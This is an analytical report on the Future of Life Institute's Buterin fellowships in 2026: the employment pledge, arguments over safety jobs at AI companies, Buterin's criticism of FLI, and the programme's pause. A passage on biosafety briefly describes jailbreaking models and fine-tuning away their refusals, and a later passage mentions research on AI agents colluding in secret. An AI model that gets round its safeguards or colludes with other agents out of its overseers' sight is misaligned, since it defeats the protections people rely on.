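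The Future of Life Institute doesn't ask its US-China governance fellows for the same promise, which is a little odd. AI companies also hire policy staff, and a governance researcher who joins a company could help it oppose the regulation that the institute wants.

### Testing the companies in 2026

The pledge applies only to companies that meet both of FLI's criteria. If FLI applied its wording strictly, the pledge would not cover a company that is racing to build AGI but also pushing for strong binding regulation. This matters because several of the five companies asked for some kind of restraint in 2026.

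On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Mandatory rules are binding, but the pledge also says "strong" without defining it. The best guide to what FLI might mean is a forum post by its co-founder Tegmark, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, which divides people into those who want to race to superintelligence safely and those who don't want to race. He wrote that the second group tends to favour standards like those of the American medicines regulator, the FDA, which he described as a strict ban on releasing drugs before independent experts approve them.

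By that standard, a law requiring companies to publish their safety tests would be binding but weak, since a company could publish alarming results and release the model anyway. OpenAI would have to support a regulator with the power to refuse a release. It would also have to be "pushing" for one, and a public statement is poor evidence of that if a company's lobbyists privately ask for something milder.

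Anthropic is the hardest of the five to judge. Its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that government action would be necessary to some extent, but that rules should be simple and burden companies no more than they have to. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) reported that the company revived the idea of a pause in AI development on 4 June, and disagreed with the idea. In September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's founder, Musk, agreed with him. But an executive who wants everyone to slow down isn't necessarily asking for a law, and may keep competing to develop AI quickly until there is one.

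Leaders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) have both praised and criticized Anthropic. In February the company refused to let the American military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In FLI's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark commended Anthropic and OpenAI for their stand, but said that people's safety shouldn't depend on a company's internal policy and that lawmakers should write the limits into law. Also in February, Anthropic dropped a commitment that could have required it to pause its own development even if competitors continued. FLI's newsletter *DoW vs. Anthropic* covered this under the heading "Anthropic vs… their own safety pledge?"

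By November Tegmark's view had hardened. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company", and Tegmark was one of its more than 80 signatories. According to UA.News' *More than 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic’s IPO*, he said that Anthropic's executives warn of human extinction within a decade while speeding up development of the AI that might cause it, and he urged investors to think twice before risking the lives of people they love.

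The signatories also accused the company of lobbying for rules that suited it and, according to *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026), of retreating on its promises about regulation. If they are right, Anthropic meets FLI's second criterion. But the statement is weak evidence by itself because, as Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) pointed out, it contains an accusation about the company's conduct but no tests of its models. The signatories also included a co-founder of xAI and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development who is unlikely to want FDA-style regulation for anyone.

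Tegmark's signature doesn't commit FLI, but it makes FLI seem unlikely to tell a fellow in late 2026 that the pledge no longer covers Anthropic. OpenAI doesn't seem much more likely to be exempted. Tegmark wrote that he invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign a 2025 statement against racing to superintelligence, and that none did.

### The case for the pledge

Nobody seems to have published a defence or criticism of the pledge under their own name. But people in AI safety have argued at length about whether to take safety jobs at AI companies, and most of their arguments also apply to the pledge.

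FLI says the pledge is meant to keep fellows independent of company money. A student who hopes to earn $400,000 at OpenAI may hesitate to publish a paper that embarrasses the company. If her alternative is a university job at $150,000, the OpenAI job pays $250,000 more before tax. The pledge cuts that difference to $50,000, so she has much less to lose by annoying OpenAI.

Tegmark gave an example of the pressure on people who already work at AI companies. Someone at a leading company told him they would have signed the 2025 statement if they hadn't feared the professional consequences. He offered to collect conditional signatures, so that employees could sign once enough of their colleagues had agreed to do the same. This is a single anonymous case, but the fear is easy to believe.

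The pledge reduces such conflicts without removing them. A former fellow who keeps half her shares still profits when the company's value rises. The pledge also concerns only jobs taken after accepting the fellowship, so it doesn't cover shares that a fellow already owns. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it of gambling with people's lives, left before all his Anthropic shares had vested, but he still had a stake in OpenAI from an earlier job. According to The Standard, he called it "blood money", said that he liked money, and then promised after some ridicule to give the whole value to AI safety organisations. Coxon wasn't a Buterin Fellow, but someone in his position could accept the fellowship and keep every share.

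FLI thinks a safety job could harm humanity, but its page gives no argument for this, and independence doesn't explain it. There are two obvious arguments. Safety researchers may make a model more reliable and therefore easier to sell, which brings in money for the next model. Critch had the same worry about alignment research. Safety researchers may also improve the company's reputation more than its safety, so investors, new staff and politicians could trust the company more than they should.

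The signatories of the November statement similarly accused Anthropic of using its image as a safe company to attract investors and employees. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a forum post, criticised the careers organisation 80,000 Hours for advertising jobs that help AI companies grow and for describing Anthropic as a safety company. Its author thought many readers would go straight to the job advertisement without learning why anyone might object.

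### The case against it

The main objection is that safety work may matter most where people build the most powerful models. A technique that works on a small public model can fail on a large one. A company's staff can test it on the large model before release, but outsiders need the company's permission. Treutlein and his colleagues could run their GPT-4 experiments in *Connecting the Dots* only because OpenAI gave them access. A researcher who needs such access also has a reason not to offend the company.

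Supporters of safety teams add that imperfect methods could still be enough. If developers can limit the damage from an untrustworthy model for a few years, they might use AI to do much of the remaining safety research. Employees can also influence a company in ways other than research. The Future of Life Institute itself reported in a 2026 newsletter that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked for an option to slow down, and their request presumably carried more weight than one from 1,000 outsiders would have.

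FLI could reply that the companies kept racing anyway, and that Coxon, who has worked at two of them, now thinks only political action will slow them. But he could describe what his colleagues believed because he had worked with them.

Both sides tend to overstate what one person changes. If a fellow turns down a job on a safety team, the company will usually hire the next candidate, so her effect on both the race and safety is only the difference between what she and that person would do. If she is much better than the other candidate, both effects are larger, and whether her taking the job does more good than harm depends on which effect one thinks is greater. Nobody has measured either. FLI asks fellows to acknowledge its conclusion but doesn't give them a calculation.

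The pledge is easier to defend as a price for taking a job at an AI company than as a judgment that the job is wrong. A fellow who believes she can prevent a catastrophe by working at Google DeepMind can still take the job, live on half her pay and give $200,000 a year to a charity that FLI also accepts. If that charity funds safety research, the money could support two postdocs on FLI's own terms. Someone who cares mainly about reducing the risk should find this fairly acceptable. But if FLI is right that the job is bad for humanity as a whole, the price may be too low, and it is strange to let a fellow keep the job because she pays it.

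The price could also put good people off applying. Suppose an applicant sees a 30% chance that she will join one of the companies straight after her doctorate and owe half of a $400,000 salary for two years. The expected donation is

0.3 × 2 × $200,000 = $120,000

compared with $200,000 in stipend over five years. If her department would have paid her a similar stipend anyway, the fellowship may not be worth the promise. The students with the best alternatives, who are often the strongest, have the most reason to refuse. Postdocs have more reason still, because they are closer to the job market.

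FLI might be happy to lose applicants who want to work for OpenAI, and anyone else can avoid the problem by first spending two years at a university or a non-profit. This argument is reasonable for a postdoc but less convincing for a 22-year-old student, who can't know which companies will exist when she graduates or what they will lobby for.

FLI lists three PhD fellows for 2026, one more than for 2025, so the pledge hasn't obviously emptied the programme, but these numbers don't show who decided not to apply. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have joined its safety fellowship since early 2025 and that over 65% of them have published work from it, while FLI has chosen 21 technical fellows since 2021. If even a few good students choose a company's programme because of the pledge, more of the field will depend on company money, which is the opposite of what FLI wants.

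Some critics object less to FLI's conclusion than to sorting people into camps. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark's post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, called his division counterproductive. A commenter on the post disliked its title because it encouraged readers to think in terms of sides instead of particular beliefs. The pledge has a similar weakness, because it treats an employee who campaigns for binding regulation the same as one who campaigns against it.

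Ordinary readers' opinions don't divide clearly into the two camps. In a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, 13% never wanted anyone to build AGI, 26% wanted some kind of pause immediately, 21% wanted a pause if a particular event occurred, and 31% preferred other regulation. Only 5% wanted to speed up AI in a safe American laboratory. The poll had only 39 votes, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that many potential applicants would agree with FLI about regulation and could still disagree about safety jobs.

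### Where earlier fellows went

Most of FLI's technical fellows accepted their awards before the pledge existed, and its wording does not apply to them retroactively. The table uses FLI's current classes.

| Class | Technical fellows | Does the pledge apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | No |
| 2023 | 3 | Almost certainly not |
| 2024 | 4 | Probably not |
| 2025 | 2 | Unclear |
| 2026 | 3 | Probably |

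FLI says its fellows have gone on to join "leading institutions", but it doesn't publish a list of their later employers. It gives a new post for only one of the 17 PhD fellows, Jin, now an assistant professor at Toronto. Oesterheld went to the non-profit Redwood Research. FLI still lists most of the others under the universities where they held their awards, so its pages don't show how many joined the five companies. Some of the class of 2022 may not have finished, since five years of funding would last until 2027.

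People also move in the other direction, as Stiennon did from OpenAI, and FLI evidently didn't think this disqualified him.

Even a full list of employers would say little about the pledge for years. Suppose that five of the 16 fellows in the first three classes joined one of the companies, and that the three fellows of 2026 would have been equally likely to do so without the pledge. The chance that none of the three would have joined anyway is

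(11/16)³ ≈ 0.32

so FLI couldn't conclude much if all three stayed away. A fellow who started a five-year award in 2026 will finish in 2031, and could still trigger the pledge by taking a job in 2033.

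## Buterin's distancing from FLI and the pause of 2026

On 13 March 2026, Vitalik Buterin wrote on X that his 2021 donation didn't mean he agreed with what the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was now doing. By 1 August, FLI had announced that it would take no fellowship applications that autumn. FLI hasn't publicly connected the two events, and nobody else seems to have offered evidence that one led to the other.

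| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January | The last postdoctoral call closes |
| 4 March | FLI and its allies publish the Pro-Human AI Declaration |
| 13 March | Buterin criticises FLI's strategy |
| End of March | FLI's own deadline for making offers to PhD applicants |
| By 1 August | FLI announces the pause |
| Between 13 August and 18 October | FLI adds a class of 2026 to its list of PhD fellows |

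### Buterin's complaint

In a post quoted in Bitcoinist's news report *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*, Buterin said that FLI had shown him a "comprehensive roadmap" in 2021 for reducing all the major existential risks. The plan covered biology, nuclear weapons and AI, along with work for peace and what he called "pro-epistemics", which means helping people know the truth when others are trying to mislead them. He thought FLI had since turned to cultural and political action instead.

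According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, Buterin also said that FLI had explained the change to him by saying that AGI had made the situation different from 2021 and that FLI had to counter the money large AI companies spend on lobbying. This is a journalist's summary of Buterin's account, so FLI might put it differently.

Much of what FLI did in 2026 fits his description. Nine days before his post, Hardin (2026) announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration in an FLI press release. A coalition of faith groups, conservative media figures, trade unions and progressive campaigners had met in New Orleans to ratify it. Anthony Aguirre, identified in the release as FLI's president and chief executive, described their movement as "an immune response" to Silicon Valley's race to replace humans. FLI's newsletters for the rest of the year advertised a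 hub for AI litigation, a brief it had filed in the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI, and a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington.

On 2 December, the Future of Life Institute's home page featured four recent projects: three that FLI classed as communications, and its AI Safety Index. The home page doesn't show how FLI spends its money, and FLI had campaigned on AI for years before this, but Buterin's description of its direction seems fair.

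### Why he thinks campaigns can backfire

Buterin's general worry was that "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools" can have unintended results, such as provoking a backlash or solving a problem in a way that is "both authoritarian and fragile".

Buterin gave the example of biosafety, where he said FLI's main approach was to put guards into AI models and bio-synthesis devices, which can make biological material such as DNA to order. The guards would make a model refuse to explain how to make a dangerous virus and a device refuse to produce one. Buterin called this very fragile because people can get around such restrictions. They can jailbreak a model with a prompt that makes it ignore its safety training, or fine-tune their own copy until it stops refusing. Jain and Lubana's wrapper experiments support the point about fine-tuning, since a few steps of further training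 could bring back abilities that seemed to have gone.

The rest of his argument is about what governments would do next. If a government relies on refusals to prevent engineered pandemics, and then discovers that anyone can download an open-source model and remove its refusals, the obvious response is to ban open-source AI. People could then use powerful models only through companies that control them. But this works only while every such company is careful, so the government has a reason to help one "good-guy" company stay ahead of all the others. Countries without such a company would have good reason to feel threatened. Buterin thought that approaches like this "make the rest of the world your enemy".

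Buterin's claims about the refusals are better supported than the conclusions he draws from them. A government could require refusals in commercial models and also pay for vaccines and better ventilation, without banning anything. Refusals that an expert can remove may still stop an amateur, and most people who might try to make a pathogen are presumably amateurs. Buterin partly allows for this by warning against "putting all your eggs" into the strategy. In the passages that Bitcoinist and CryptoPotato quote, he doesn't give an example of a well-funded safety campaign that ended in authoritarian rules.

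FLI's reported reason is also a serious answer to Buterin. If AI companies are already spending heavily on lobbying, politics will involve large pools of money whether or not FLI takes part, and staying out would leave the companies with less opposition. He could reply that two rich lobbies fighting over who controls AI might produce worse rules than one would, but this is very hard to test.

Buterin still agreed with some of what FLI was doing. He praised *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI signed alongside organisations as different as the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. According to Bitcoinist, he called it a "very good philosophical path forward" because it could unite people around keeping humans in charge and preventing AI from concentrating power. So his objection was mainly to FLI's methods, since a coalition that opposes concentrated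 power is unlikely to want one company to dominate the world.

### What he would rather fund

Buterin prefers to fund technology that helps people defend themselves. He calls this approach "d/acc", where "d" stands mainly for "defensive" and "acc" for "acceleration". MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026) gives secure hardware and pandemic detection as examples, and reports that he wants such tools to be open-source. CryptoPotato puts his recent funding for secure hardware and related systems at about $40 million, less than a tenth of what he says FLI made from his tokens.

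He had held this view for some time. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responds to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted technology to advance with far less restraint. Buterin agreed that technology could make the future vastly better than the present, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed. He wrote that some inventions reduce the harm that others do, and he didn't expect companies to choose the right ones simply by maximising profit. He thanked Jaan Tallinn, a member of FLI's board, for comments on the essay, so at least one person at FLI knew his position more than two years before the post.

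A system that detects new viruses in sewage shows why this approach appeals to him. It warns of an outbreak whether the virus came from a bat, a laboratory accident or a terrorist using a jailbroken AI model. It also doesn't depend on AI companies blocking dangerous requests, and a country can install it without its rivals' agreement.

It is harder to think of a defence against a superintelligent AI that its developers can't control, which is the danger most Buterin Fellows work on. Secure hardware would make it harder for such a system to break into other computers, but the system might still persuade people to help it. Buterin's strategy will appeal to people who think defenders can keep up with the most capable AI, but others will probably want governments to stop companies from building it, as FLI does.

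Aguirre replied to the post that there was still agreement on several technical approaches. Protecting advanced AI from cyberattacks is probably one of them, because Buterin funds secure hardware and FLI's definition of AI existential safety research includes such protection. This doesn't settle the disagreement over political campaigns.

Buterin was still making a similar case in December. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*, he criticised a strategy called Plan C, in which safety-minded laboratories would get ahead of developers they trust less and then push for a worldwide halt. He thought this could make the laboratories distrust each other, and argued for wider access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

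Bitcoinist and CryptoPotato quote Buterin on campaigns, biosafety and open-source AI, but neither reports any comment from him on the fellowships named after him. The fellowships mostly pay for technical research, so they are arguably closer to what he says he wants than FLI's campaigns are, but he doesn't seem to have said so.

### The notice

The Future of Life Institute announced on its main fellowships page and on the pages for the individual technical awards that it was taking a pause "to reflect on the program and reassess its direction for the future". It said it had no timetable to share and encouraged prospective applicants "to plan accordingly". The pause covers all three fellowships, including the one in US-China AI governance.

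FLI didn't say what it wanted to reassess. In the notice, it wrote that it was "immensely proud" of the fellows and gave no hint that their work had disappointed it, though an organisation would be unlikely to say so publicly.

The earliest reliably dated archived copy of the notice is from 1 August 2026, but FLI could have posted it weeks or months earlier. It is therefore unclear how long after Buterin's post FLI decided on the pause, or whether it was already considering one when he wrote the post. FLI says he has no role in its decisions, and the order of the two events is not enough to show that his criticism caused the pause.

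The pause evidently didn't cancel awards from the call that had already closed, because FLI still appointed a class of 2026. On 13 August, its page for PhD fellows carried the notice but listed nobody for that year. By 18 October, it listed three people. FLI had promised to make its offers by the end of March, so it had probably chosen them well before their names appeared.

The status of the postdoctoral award is less clear. On 24 October, more than nine months after the last call closed, the Future of Life Institute still listed no postdoctoral fellows after the class of 2024.

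### Do current fellows keep their money?

FLI's notice covers only new applications. FLI hasn't publicly promised that existing fellows will keep their funding, but nothing suggests they will lose it. In October, FLI still described the PhD award as lasting five years, and the terms of the last call, as copied by Granted AI, don't make a fellow's funding depend on whether FLI selects later fellows.

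This matters most to the newest fellows. A student who started in autumn 2026 is relying on FLI to pay until 2031. If FLI ended the programme now, its terms would still require it to pay for nearly all of her doctorate.

Postdocs have more reason to worry, because FLI reviews their funding every year. A postdoc in the class of 2024 who began that autumn would need FLI's approval during the pause to receive a third and final year of funding. FLI hasn't said whether its reassessment affects these renewals.

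### Silence until December

FLI invited people to subscribe to its newsletter for updates. *AI at the Vatican*, a newsletter issue from September 2025, had announced the new fellowship call in its subtitle and listed it first in its contents. By contrast, none of the summaries of 2026 issues in FLI's archive, as of 3 December, mentions the fellowships. The summaries cover only the main items, so an issue could still mention the pause further down.

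The Future of Life Institute's newsletter doesn't seem to have given Buterin's criticism much space either. The first issue after his post, *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?*, led with the declaration he had praised. Its other main subjects were AI and cancer, a proposed moratorium on data centres, and military AI.

FLI's wording about the pause hadn't changed in the latest stored copy, from 24 October. So by early December, FLI had apparently said nothing more about why it paused, what it was considering, or when it would decide.

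### What it means for applicants

A student who wants to begin a PhD in September 2027 would normally have applied to FLI in November 2026 and known by the end of March whether it would fund her doctorate. She can still apply to universities in December, but FLI won't reimburse her application fees, and she needs a department, an advisor or another funder to support her.

A professor who agreed to take her because she would bring her own money now has a problem. At a stipend of $40,000 and an illustrative $30,000 for tuition, she would cost

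5 × ($40,000 + $30,000) = $350,000

over five years. If the professor has to find this from a grant for medical imaging, she may end up working on medical imaging.

FLI hasn't said that it will reopen the fellowships, so she could wait for a call that never comes. Even if one opened in September 2027, on the same schedule as before, she couldn't start a funded PhD until autumn 2028. Starting in 2027 with other funding and applying later as an existing student would usually be better. Under the old rules, though, she would then have to show that her existing funding didn't allow AI existential safety research.

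Someone finishing a doctorate in summer 2027 is less able to wait. PhD students can apply for outside funding in their second or third year, but a new postdoc needs a salary immediately. If the only available job is on a professor's existing project, the postdoc may have to leave AI safety for a few years or join a company.

Other funders are still choosing PhD students in related fields. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* names 14 fellows from 240 applications, or about one in 17. Applications rose 35% from the fellowship's first round in 2025. One new fellow will study how AI agents might secretly coordinate, and another will build decoy agents to test whether others are colluding. The fellowship would suit a student interested in the problems that Oesterheld and Jin study, but it is a less obvious choice for someone who wants to study the inner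 workings of a single model.

Few awards were lost. FLI lists three PhD fellows and two governance fellows for 2026, so a similar class for 2027 would have had about five people, and most applicants would have been rejected anyway. FLI's own pages are a more reliable source for applicants than other lists, which can be out of date. On 13 August, after FLI had announced the pause, Harvard FAS's *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety* still listed a January deadline.
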